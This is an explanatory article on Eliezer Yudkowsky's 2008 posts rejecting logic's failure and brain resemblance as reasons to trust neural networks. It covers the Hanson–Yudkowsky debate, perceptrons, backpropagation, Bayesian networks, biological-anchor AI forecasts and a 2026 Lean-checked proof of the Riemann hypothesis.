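# Yudkowsky's "Logical or Connectionist AI?" and "Failure by Analogy" (2008)

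## The 2008 posts and the AI they were about

*Logical or Connectionist AI?* and *Failure By Analogy* are two blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published on 17 and 18 November 2008. Both criticize bad reasons for trusting an AI design. The first rejects the argument that neural networks (programs loosely inspired by nerve cells, which learn from examples) would produce intelligence because programs based on formal logic had not. The second rejects the argument that they would do so because they resemble the brain. Four related posts from the same few weeks add that people who build an AI should understand why it will work. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and readers still dispute whether the posts amounted to a failed prediction.

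### Overcoming Bias and the AI-Foom debate

The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog on cognitive and social science. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were its principal contributors between 2006 and 2009, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky says on his website that he could write much faster in blog form, and that most of his writing started on Overcoming Bias and is now on LessWrong, a later community blog.

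Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research charity in Palo Alto (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. His main concern was "Friendly AI", his term at the time for AI whose goals are reliably good for people. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher.

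Yudkowsky's posts began with *Selling Nonapples* on 13 November and continued to *Failure By Affective Analogy* on 18 November, with one more in December. In the same week in November, he and Hanson began a long public argument over whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects that exchange in a book of 62 chapters ("foom" stands for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly). The table lists the six posts and the start of the debate by date.

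| Date (2008) | Author | Post | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Hanson | *Fund UberTool?* | What would persuade an investor that one firm's self-improving tools could take over the world |
| 13 November | Hanson | *Engelbart as UberTool?* | Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, as a real case of such a plan |
| 13 November | Yudkowsky | *Selling Nonapples* | Rejecting the usual way to build a robot does not supply another way |
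| 15 November | Hanson | *Friendly Teams* | Engelbart's team displaced nobody, because tools need thousands of small insights |
| 15 November | Yudkowsky | *The Nature of Logic* | Logic carries truth from premises to conclusions, and a mind needs much more than that |
| 16 November | Hanson | *Friendliness Factors* | What lets one competitor pull far ahead of the others |
| 17 November | Yudkowsky | *Logical or Connectionist AI?* | The choice between the two schools of AI is a false one |
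| 18 November | Yudkowsky | *Failure By Analogy* | A machine does not work because it looks like something that works |
| 18 November | Yudkowsky | *Failure By Affective Analogy* | Praise for one thing tells nobody how a similar thing will perform |
| 18 November | Yudkowsky | *The Weak Inside View* | When to reason from causes and when from past trends |
| 18 November | Hanson | *Setting the Stage* | Where the two men agree and disagree |
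| 7 December | Yudkowsky | *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* | Not knowing how a network solves its problem is no point in its favour |

The debate book reprints only the last of Yudkowsky's six posts on AI design, as chapter 45. The other five formed a separate series, each linking back to the one before. The LessWrong wiki later grouped the first three as their own sequence.

Separating the two lines of writing is a little artificial, since they share an argument and even examples. In *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky asks how shocked a person could justifiably be if a given piece of reasoning turned out to be wrong. Someone could justifiably be very shocked to find Mercury in the orbit of Mars, but not at all shocked if house prices fell after twenty years of rising. *The Weak Inside View*, published the same day, reuses both examples against Hanson's method of projecting long-run growth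 rates. Hanson was taking what forecasters call the outside view, which predicts a case from the record of similar cases. Yudkowsky answered that such a record is a poor guide once the causes behind it change, and that a rough model of the causes then does better, though it yields only loose, qualitative conclusions.

Hanson agreed with some of this. *Setting the Stage* lists seven points of agreement, including that it is better to ignore the silly things people say about machine intelligence than to believe the opposite, and that mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with "trend fitting and crude analogies". Hanson soon defended his own comparisons as abstractions, not analogies. He and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky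 put it above 10%. He named direct hand-coding and the emulation of real human brains as feasible routes to machine intelligence, but not the training of large neural networks, which reflects how the subject looked in 2008.

### Logical AI

People who heard that Yudkowsky worked in AI often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems. They were assuming that AI was divided into two schools. Expert systems, collections of if-then rules drawn from specialists, were the best-known commercial product of the older school.

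That older school, logical AI, also goes by the nickname GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI". Its programs store facts as sentences in a formal language and derive new sentences from them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, had proposed the general scheme early on: write down what the system needs to know, and let a general-purpose procedure work out what to do. The standard toy example has a person type two sentences into a database:

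- Human(Socrates)
- For every x, if Human(x) then Mortal(x)

The program replaces x with "Socrates" in the second sentence, which gives "if Human(Socrates) then Mortal(Socrates)". The first sentence meets that condition, so the program adds Mortal(Socrates) to the database. If the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. An outsider can read every step and change the system's behaviour by adding a sentence.

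The weakness is that the program doesn't use the meanings of its words. If you replace "Human" with "G17" and "Mortal" with "G18" throughout, it carries out exactly the same derivation. It can't look at a man and recognize that he is human. The person who typed in the facts did that, and Yudkowsky complained that in such systems the typist had done most of the thinking. He called their symbols "suggestively named LISP tokens", after LISP, a programming language popular in AI research.

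### Connectionism and the perceptron

Connectionism, the newer school, builds systems out of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that the system adjusts as it learns. Yudkowsky had been writing about both schools since at least 1998. In the email *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered a correspondent who expected memory, imagination and intuition to emerge eventually from artificial networks. He described connectionism as the belief that nobody can program intelligence explicitly and that "it has to be caught in a neural net". He dismissed both schools as "flat wrong" and insisted that thought has to be programmed by hand, with a lot of hard work.

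The history that Yudkowsky tells in 2008 starts with the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. It has a set of inputs and a single output unit. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the unit works as follows:

1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, together with a constant b called the bias: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.
2. It outputs 1 if the sum is greater than 0, and otherwise outputs 0.
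3. In training, the procedure compares the output with the right answer. If they match, nothing changes. If the unit gave 0 and should have given 1, the procedure adds a fixed step to the bias and to the weight of every input that was on. If the unit gave 1 and should have given 0, it subtracts the step instead.

Suppose the unit must learn the logical function AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The weights and bias start at 0, and the step is 1. On the input (1, 1) the sum is 0, so the unit wrongly outputs 0, and the procedure raises w₁, w₂ and b to 1. On the input (0, 1) the sum is now 2, so the unit wrongly outputs 1, and the procedure lowers w₂ and b to 0. It leaves w₁ at 1 because the first input was 0. If some choice of weights and bias gets every example right, the errors stop after a finite number of corrections.

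For some tasks no such choice exists. The function XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A perceptron that computed it would have to satisfy four conditions, one for each possible input:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no perceptron can compute XOR, however long it trains. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and a perceptron draws one straight line across it. Computing XOR requires separating one pair of diagonally opposite corners from the other pair, which no single straight line can do.

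Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this limitation in 1969 in their book *Perceptrons*. Yudkowsky writes that it stopped research on neural networks for ten years. One commenter objected that he was repeating the folklore about the book, whose methods reach well beyond XOR. The commenter's example was telling whether a picture contains one connected object or several. The commenter believed, but admitted having no proof, that even a many-layered network without loops would need about as many layers as the picture has points. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said later methods invalidated the book, and that he was not surprised if nobody had trained a network to do this. The commenter's guess about layers is too high. A network can first compute which points touch, then which are connected by a path of two steps, then four, then eight, so the number of layers need only grow with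 the logarithm of the number of points, although this method requires an enormous number of units.

### Layers and backpropagation

Adding "hidden" units between the inputs and the output does not let a network compute XOR if those units only add up weighted inputs. If the first layer is h = Ax + a and the second is y = Bh + c, where A and B are tables of weights and a and c are biases, then substituting for h gives y = (BA)x + (Ba + c), which is again one table of weights and one bias. A hundred such layers reduce to one in the same way, and one layer cannot compute XOR.

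Hidden units that do something nonlinear, such as switching on at a threshold, avoid this problem. One hidden unit can fire when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which detects that at least one input is on, and another can fire when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which detects that both are on. An output unit that fires when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off computes XOR. A person picked these weights, but for a long time nobody had a good way for a network to find them by itself, because a weight deep inside affects the output only through other units. Trying random changes and keeping the helpful ones takes far too much computing.

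Backpropagation solves the problem with calculus. It needs units that respond smoothly, so the abrupt threshold gives way to a curve such as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which climbs gradually from 0 to 1. Take a network with one layer of hidden units, and leave out the biases for brevity. Hidden unit j computes hⱼ, which is σ applied to the sum of its inputs xᵢ times their weights vⱼᵢ. The output y is σ applied to the sum of the hⱼ times their weights wⱼ. If the right answer is t, let the error be E = ½(y − t)². One round of training then goes like this:

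1. Run the input forward through the network and record every hⱼ and y.
2. Compute δ = (y − t) · y(1 − y). This is the rate at which the error changes as the sum entering the output unit changes; y(1 − y) is the slope of the curve σ at that point.
3. The effect of each output weight wⱼ on the error is δ · hⱼ.
4. Pass the responsibility back. For hidden unit j, compute δⱼ = δ · wⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ).
5. The effect of each hidden weight vⱼᵢ on the error is δⱼ · xᵢ.
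6. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

In a deeper network, step 4 repeats layer by layer back to the inputs. One forward pass and one backward pass give the effect of every weight, whereas testing a million weights separately would take a million runs.

Yudkowsky thought backpropagation "ridiculously simple" in hindsight. He wrote that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed it took a couple of hours, or three days at most, to get there from perceptrons. By his count it took seventeen years, from 1957 to 1974, when Paul Werbos described the method in a doctoral thesis. He concluded that if an idea this simple took that long, nobody should put off the theory of safe, or "Friendly", AI on the grounds that AI itself is thirty years away. Some commenters doubted that the delay would repeat itself, because there were now many more researchers and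 much more computing power. Another, who remembered the 1980s, blamed the field's culture, saying that AI researchers did not learn continuous mathematics and did not want to see it in their papers. If that is right, the delay had at least as much to do with the habits of one research community as with the difficulty of the idea.

The method caught on only in the mid-1980s, and a boom followed as enthusiasm for expert systems faded. Brooks, the roboticist whose designs *Selling Nonapples* criticizes, remarked at the time that entrepreneurs were cranking out business plans for neural networks, although the networks had rarely accomplished anything outside a computer simulation.

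By 2008 that boom was long over. Neural networks were useful for narrow tasks such as reading handwritten digits, but they usually had only three layers, counting input and output, and many machine learning researchers preferred other methods. That changed in 2012, when a much deeper network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Today's leading AI systems are all neural networks. *The Neuron That Wanted to Be God* describes even the network behind ChatGPT as a slightly improved version of a model neuron older than the perceptron.

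## Why the failure of logic was no argument for neural networks

Yudkowsky kept hearing people argue that intelligence was not logical because logical systems had not produced real AI. They concluded that designing a mind from the top down could not work, and that the field needed bottom-up methods such as neural networks. He criticized this argument in three posts over five days, starting with a case from robotics.

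### Selling nonapples

Rodney Brooks built robots out of many small modules that each react to their own inputs by reflex, a design he called the subsumption architecture. No module holds a map of the world, and nothing in the robot makes a plan. In the standard example, an insect-like robot lifts its leg higher when the leg bumps into an obstacle, without representing the obstacle or working out a way round it. Brooks expected intelligent behaviour to emerge from many such reflexes interacting with one another and with the surroundings.

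Yudkowsky objected that this mostly describes what the robot lacks. He compared Brooks to a wagon-maker whose wooden wagon keeps catching fire, and who announces that the next one will be made of nonwood. Ruling out wood leaves almost every other material available, so somebody still has to choose iron or something else. Similarly, a designer who stops making the modules run in step has to find another way to keep them from interfering with each other. Under subsumption the programmer does this by hand, and the job gets harder with every module.

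His contrasting example was Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford roboticist and critic of Brooks whose team won DARPA's 2005 desert race for driverless cars. Thrun also wrote a programming language, CES ("C++ for Embedded Systems"). In CES a variable can hold a probability distribution, which makes it easy to combine readings from several unreliable sensors. The programmer can also leave gaps in the code for the system to fill by training on examples. The training uses techniques such as gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error also used to train neural networks. Thrun's program for a mail-delivery robot that could navigate corridors took 137 lines of code and less than two hours of training. He estimated that comparable systems needed at least a hundred times as much code. Another program, for working out a robot's position, took 52 lines in CES instead of 5,000.

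These figures show that CES saved work on the kind of task Thrun designed it for. They don't come from building the same robot both ways, and a short program can't necessarily be extended into a more capable one.

The commenters knew of better results for subsumption than Yudkowsky did. As he understood it, commercial systems rarely used subsumption because it was nearly impossible to program. He granted that the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner from Brooks's company iRobot, was an exception and had no doubt earned more than the race's prize money. A commenter called Shane had once asked a roboticist at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, about subsumption. The roboticist, who had run a German team that won the robot-soccer world cup, told him that as far as he knew all the top teams used it, because it worked really well and was the simplest way to program many things. Yudkowsky replied that this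 didn't match what he had found, and that he would treat his own information as unstable until he had more evidence.

Another commenter, Yvain, defended "not X" as advice, arguing that if an area of ideas looks very attractive but contains nothing useful, telling people to stay out helps a lot, even though it doesn't tell them where to go. Yvain compared this to a mile's journey that starts in a ditch, where climbing the few metres up to the road may take most of the effort. People who hear "not X" also think about the problem again without making the same mistake, rather than choosing at random from everything else. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, at least where the trouble is a specific bad belief.

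Yvain's defence seems right for a field that had put so much effort into logic for so long. But it supports trying alternatives to logic, and neural networks were only one of them.

Hanson added that economists hear the same thing all the time from critics who want "non-equilibrium" or "non-selfish" economics. A later commenter answered that behavioural economists do offer specific replacements, such as hyperbolic discounting, a formula for how people undervalue later rewards. By that test neural networks were not nonapples either, because backpropagation is a definite procedure. Yudkowsky wrote that it worked well on a wide class of problems. So he was objecting to the argument people made for networks, which relied on logic's failure.

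### What logic is good for

Some people concluded from the failure of logical AI that reason was inadequate and that machines needed emotions. Yudkowsky thought they had misunderstood what logic does. Each logical step, such as the inference that Socrates is mortal, leads from true premises to a true conclusion, so a chain of a million steps does too.

This is very useful for checking computer chips. To test by brute force whether a chip multiplies 64-bit numbers correctly, an engineer would have to try 2¹²⁸ pairs, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion. A proof that starts from a description of the transistors covers every pair at once. This works because a transistor is nearly always clearly on or clearly off, so the description fits the chip almost perfectly.

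Facts about people and everyday objects are less reliable. Suppose that each step in a derivation brings in a new premise, that each premise has a 99.9% chance of being true, and that the errors are independent. The chance that every premise is true falls as the derivation gets longer:

- after 10 steps it is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99
- after 1,000 steps it is about 0.37
- after a million steps it is about 10⁻⁴³⁵

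Logic also has no natural way to retract a conclusion. Once a program has proved a statement, it can discard the proof, because no new premise can invalidate it. In Yudkowsky's example, a burglar alarm suggests a burglary, but if there has just been an earthquake, the earthquake probably set it off. Researchers tried to handle such cases with "nonmonotonic" logics, which can retract earlier conclusions. But a rule such as "an alarm means a burglar, unless there was an earthquake" fails when the police have seen the burglar, because news of an earthquake should not change the conclusion then.

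A Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain events linked by conditional probabilities, deals with all of this. To take illustrative figures, let a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1% chance on a given day, independently of each other, and let either one always set off the alarm, which never sounds otherwise. There are four possible cases:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Alarm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
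| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |
| No | No | No | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 |

When the alarm sounds, the last case is ruled out. The other three add up to 0.0199, and the two with a burglary add up to 0.01, so the chance of a burglary rises from 1% to 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the first and third cases remain, and the chance of a burglary is 0.0001/0.01, which is 1% again. The alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary because the earthquake fully explains it. If the police had reported a burglary instead, only the first two cases would remain, and the burglary would stay certain whatever the radio reported.

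Nobody had to write a special rule for retracting anything. In networks without loops, a program can update each event's probability using messages from its immediate neighbours, and the result is provably correct. Larger networks with loops are harder, and programs often have to approximate. Still, the example supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that uncertain reasoning has its own mathematics, and that the failure of logical AI was not a failure of mathematical thinking about AI.

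Another limit of logic is that its rules determine whether a step is valid but not which step to take next. Yudkowsky therefore thought logic was better suited to checking proofs than to finding them. He wrote that in 2008, proving a chip correct still required a human to suggest what to prove along the way.

### The Lemon Glazing Fallacy

*Logical or Connectionist AI?* reduces the argument for neural networks to a template that works for any new idea at all:

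1. All previous attempts at AI failed to produce true intelligence.
2. All previous attempts lacked delicious lemon glazing.
3. Therefore AI with delicious lemon glazing will work.

Nobody would accept the failure of another technique as an argument for lemon glazing. Yudkowsky thought people accepted this argument for neural networks because they believed there were only two options. If somebody proposes technique 420 because technique 283 has failed, the obvious response is to ask about all the other techniques, but people don't ask when 420 and its opposite seem to be the only ones. He blamed this belief on marketing that had presented neural networks as a rebellion against order and authority. *Failure By Affective Analogy* lists the contrasts behind that image, including top-down against bottom-up and centralized against distributed, and always puts the side cast as bad first.

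Suppose, for illustration, that exactly one approach leads to general intelligence, and that somebody gives logic a 50% chance of being the one, neural networks 5% and everything else 45%. If logic is then ruled out, the other two probabilities double so that they add up to 100%. Neural networks rise to 10%, and everything else to 90%. Neural networks would reach 100% only if everything else had started at 0%, which is what a two-way choice between logic and neural networks assumes.

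Yudkowsky went further than this. He believed that logical AI would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon, but he based that on his own view of intelligence. He wrote that this conclusion did not follow, "even as suggestive evidence", from the failure of a thousand systems written in Prolog, a logic programming language. That is too strong. Failures are evidence against an approach, and the evidence is stronger the more likely a good approach was to have succeeded by then. Suppose logic had a 50% chance of being the right approach and, if it was, a 20% chance of succeeding by 2008. Its failure would then be weak evidence against it, lowering the 50% to about 44%.

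The same reasoning applies to neural networks, which, as Yudkowsky pointed out, had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. The table adds that failure, again with a 20% chance of earlier success, and treats the other approaches as hardly tried.

| What happened | Logic | Neural networks | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Logic ruled out completely | 0% | 10% | 90% |
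| Logic tried without success | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Logic and networks both tried without success | 45% | 4.5% | 51% |

On these figures, the record up to 2008 leaves the case for neural networks slightly weaker than it was at the start. Yudkowsky's remark about Prolog is easier to defend as a warning about what to blame for the failures. He noted that all the failed systems also ran on silicon, and nobody concluded that transistors should be made of carbon. The systems also ran on slow computers, and speed turned out to matter a great deal for neural networks.

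The later success of neural networks doesn't make the argument sound, because the same template would have supported Brooks's reflex robots equally well. One commenter gave a better reason to favour networks, that they imitate the human brain, which is known to produce intelligence. That would justify giving them a starting probability above 5%, and Yudkowsky took up this reason the next day.

### Systems that fit neither side

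Yudkowsky argued that logic and neural networks do not cover all of AI, and he gave three examples of systems that he thought belonged to neither. One example is Bayesian networks. They are parallel and decentralized, as neural networks were supposed to be, but they come with proofs of correctness, and a programmer can either write in their probabilities or let them learn from data.

His second example was a robot he had seen in a talk at the opening seminar of Redwood Neuroscience, a brain research institute. It started out walking and learned to run in about a minute. A "neural network" of about twenty neurons controlled it, which the builders had copied from detailed biological studies. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders knew how the whole network worked. The network had little in common with one trained by backpropagation.

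The third was Google's translation program. Somebody at a conference told Yudkowsky that it was a triumph for the anti-logic side, because the team had built an Arabic translator from a huge collection of texts although none of them spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky answered that their not speaking Arabic was no more significant than Deep Blue's programmers being poor chess players. Peter Norvig of Google, who was also there, told him that the team had started with a real Bayesian calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it.

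This last example is the weakest of the three. The commenter who remembered the 1980s also argued that for many people "neural networks" had meant continuous methods in general, rather than the discrete steps of logic. The logic camp was broad too, and its researchers had been exploring several kinds of logic from the 1970s on. The commenter saw a big cultural change from one range of methods to another, though neither school was a single, precisely defined method. Ashok Goel, writing in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), divides the schools differently. Goel thinks connectionists are really committed to learning associations from data, whatever the algorithm, while the symbolic school starts from knowledge, and that each side likes to attack a caricature of the other. By that division, Google's translator is clearly connectionist, and the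 stranger at the conference had a point. Google began moving the service to neural networks in 2016.

So the divide was more real than Yudkowsky allowed, but this barely strengthens the argument he was attacking. Suppose 10 of the 45 points for "everything else" belong to discrete methods, and all discrete methods fail along with logic. Neural networks then have 5 of the remaining 40 points, or 12.5% instead of 10%, and the other continuous methods have the rest.

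### Hybrids and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Minsky (1990) had already rejected the choice between the two schools in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, calling the question of which approach is best "simply a wrong question". Unlike Yudkowsky, he concluded that large systems should use both. Minsky thought that symbolic systems were good at planning, searching through possibilities and analysing sentences, that connectionist networks were good at recognizing patterns and retrieving knowledge, and that each was weak at what the other did well. He wanted a further layer of machinery to switch between them when one got stuck.

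Yudkowsky made fun of such proposals, pitying people who strain to think beyond logic and neural networks and then come up with a mixture of the two. He wrote that a compromise isn't always the best option, even if it sounds wise. This argument works against someone who wants a hybrid for the sake of balance, but it doesn't apply to Minsky's reason, which was that the two kinds of system can do different things. In his 1998 email, Yudkowsky himself had kept a small place for classical AI, which his own design would use only as a person uses a pocket calculator.

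Yudkowsky and Minsky also disagreed about what should replace the choice between logical and connectionist AI. Yudkowsky wanted a single mathematical understanding of thought in which logic and probability each had a proper place. Minsky thought that kind of ambition was the source of the trouble. He wrote that both schools were trying to explain intelligence the way physicists explain matter, from as few assumptions as possible, even though the brain is a product of evolution with thousands of specialized parts.

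In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, combined the two technologies to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI system Claude, which is a neural network, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, introduced in 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Mathematicians write proofs in its formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by the rules. Lean's logic is richer than the kind in the Socrates example, but it also preserves truth from one line to the next.

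The proof passed every check within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the raw proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a second kernel separately checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on and found no errors. If each had carried an independent 0.1% risk of error, the chance of all of them being right would have been about 10⁻⁶⁴⁵.

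This fits well with what Yudkowsky wrote about logic in 2008. He said that logic could preserve truth through a million steps but could not find the steps, and here a neural network and a mathematician found them while Lean checked them. He also said that logic cannot connect its symbols to what they are about, and human experts still had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean's library expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

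The proof fits his mockery of hybrids much less well. A neural network working with a logical checker is a hybrid, and by late 2026 such hybrids were no longer unusual. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lean also played a major role in that September's two rival projects on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Lean's website describes a library of mathematics for which AI systems write and review the code, people set the direction, and the kernel checks the proofs.

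Minsky was closer to right about hybrids, but he nearly reversed the division of labour. He expected the symbolic part to do the reasoning, because he considered purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well". One reason he gave was that they lacked an adequate short-term memory. Today's language models get round this by writing out their intermediate steps as text and reading them back. In the Riemann proof, the neural network did much of the reasoning, and the symbolic system, Lean, checked it. Lean was also an outside tool, whereas Minsky had imagined both kinds of machinery working side by side within one mind.

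## Why resemblance to the brain was no argument for neural networks

In *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky rejected the argument that people should expect a lot from neural networks because the human brain is a network of neurons and it thinks. He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that the network and the brain share only "the spiderwebby look". He also asked why anyone should compare such a network to a human brain rather than to an earthworm's, which has neurons too.

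### The argument from resemblance

The reasoning he attacked starts with somebody who wants a machine that does a certain thing. Something else already does it, so the person builds a machine with one or two of the same visible features and expects the same result. Yudkowsky's examples all follow this pattern:

| What people make | What it resembles | Shared feature | What they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
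| Lead coated with lemon glazing | Gold | Yellow colour | It will turn into gold |
| A machine with flapping wings | A bird | Flapping | It will fly |
| A circuit board | An abacus | Small round beads | It will add |
| A neural network | A human brain | Many connected units | It will think |

Yudkowsky pictured reality answering arguments from resemblance with "So what?" The circuit board does add, but not because of its beads of solder, and it would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. Nobody could justifiably be shocked that the alchemist's glazed lead is still lead.

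Yudkowsky had written about this mistake before, in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, which came out on 22 June 2008 according to MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, part of a later rerun of the series on LessWrong. He traced the mistake to the "Law of Similarity", the principle of magic by which pouring water on the ground is supposed to bring rain. He allowed one exception, for a network as similar to human brains as human brains are to each other.

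Yudkowsky also argued that nobody knew which features of the brain mattered. Brains may work well because natural selection improved their design for so long, and they may consist of neurons only because no better material was available to evolution. Resemblance to the brain is therefore some evidence that a machine will be intelligent, but a single shared feature is very little evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the brain has ten notable features, each with an independent 50% chance of being essential to intelligence. A machine that copies only one of them has a (½)⁹ chance, or about 0.2%, of having everything essential. If it copies five, the chance is (½)⁵, or about 3%.

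Yudkowsky contrasted this with the Wright brothers, who looked at birds but didn't use them in calculating that their aeroplane would fly. They computed lift from the formula L = k·S·V²·C, where S is the wing area, V the airspeed, k a constant for air, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. They measured C for many model wings in a wind tunnel, and found that the accepted value of k, 0.005 in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, was too high. The right value was about 0.0033. Their 1903 machine had 510 square feet of wing and weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. Assuming C was 0.5, it needed an airspeed of √(750 / (0.0033 × 510 × 0.5)), or about 30 miles per hour, to take off. The old constant would have given 24, which is too slow.

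Yudkowsky thought analogy sometimes works. Someone who has crossed one river on a fallen log can reasonably try another log at the next river. But analogy gets less reliable as the things compared become more complex and less alike, as success requires narrower conditions, and as the person comparing them understands less about how they work inside. Nobody could build a toaster oven by analogy. Mathematicians use analogy a lot, but they can see everything they are comparing, and once an analogy has suggested a theorem, they prove it independently.

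He added that a single difference can ruin an analogy, because two otherwise identical computations can give completely unrelated results if their inputs differ by one bit. This is true of some systems, such as encryption programs, but many others tolerate small differences. A trained neural network, for example, usually behaves much the same after small changes to its weights.

*Failure By Affective Analogy* describes a version of the argument that appeals to feelings, in which someone praises one thing to raise hopes for another, as in "Neural networks are emergent, just like capitalism". The alchemist argues in the same way that lemon glazing must be powerful because it delights the tongue as gold delights the eye. Yudkowsky had seen people reason like this about AI safety too, as if giving a machine the properties of democracy and love would make it friendly. He thought this kind of reasoning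 had also produced the false promises about AI in old newspapers. Futurists who grew up reading those promises were so disappointed that they now put AI a hundred years away, which he considered equally poor reasoning.

### Matching the brain's computing power

Some people counted the signals that pass between neurons each second and proposed to buy a supercomputer that could do as many operations. Yudkowsky imagined questioning such a person, who could not justify a figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second to somebody who had never heard of a brain, or explain why computing power should have anything to do with intelligence.

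The second question now has a good answer. Researchers have measured how a network's errors in predicting text shrink as they train it with more computing power, and the resulting curves, called scaling laws, don't rely on any comparison with brains. But the curves don't show how much computing power human-level intelligence takes, and forecasters kept going back to biology for that number.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) recounts the history of these forecasts as a series of imaginary conversations. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI around 2010. Yudkowsky replies that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when computers first get 20 watts of power. Brains and computers use electricity differently, and he sees no reason to think they use computation in the same way.

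His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The blogger Scott Alexander explains its method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The central version goes roughly like this:

1. The brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An AI of similar ability might be ten times less efficient, so it needs 10¹⁶.
2. If each of its parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) accounts for about ten of those operations, it has 10¹⁵ parameters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹.
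3. Scaling laws from past projects give the computation needed to train a network of that size. It comes to at least 10³⁰ operations, and more if the network has to wait a long time to find out whether it did well.
4. Trends in chip prices, budgets and algorithms show when somebody could afford that.

Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. She also gave some weight to other biological comparisons. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. She estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed about 10⁴¹. These figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and she had to use her own judgment to choose among the comparisons. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the brain does not determine the answer.

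In the essay, Yudkowsky's imagined defender of the report said that the forecast was at least a soft upper limit, because new methods can only reduce the computation AI needs. Yudkowsky answered that people who don't know how to build a mind may waste far more computation than biology does. He noted that Cotra's own proposal would use ten trillion times as much computation as the single brain that earlier forecasters had used as a yardstick. He also thought her dates were too late, but he based that on his own view of AI, not on biology.

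Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that most of the report's assumptions had held up better than those of its critics. Cotra was right that bigger networks would keep improving, and she predicted the AI boom. But Alexander concluded that a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible, since most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He blamed the error mainly on Cotra's estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed, for which she had only one study.

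The speed of algorithmic progress can make a large difference. Suppose AI needs a million times more computation than today's largest training run, and chips and budgets together double the supply every year. The gap then closes in about 15 years if better algorithms halve the requirement every three years, but in about 8 if they halve it every eight months.

This partly supports both sides. Cotra got a lot right by treating computing power as the main driver of progress, an idea that Yudkowsky's questions in 2008 had made sound foolish. But her forecast went wrong because she misjudged how quickly people would find better ways to build AI, which she could not have learned from any fact about the brain.

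### Hanson's defence of comparison

In the comments on *Failure By Analogy*, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was simply telling people to prefer better analogies. He had already complained, in the comments on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, that a few examples of failed analogies prove little. He added that a likeness that seems superficial to one person may be structural to someone who understands the right abstractions.

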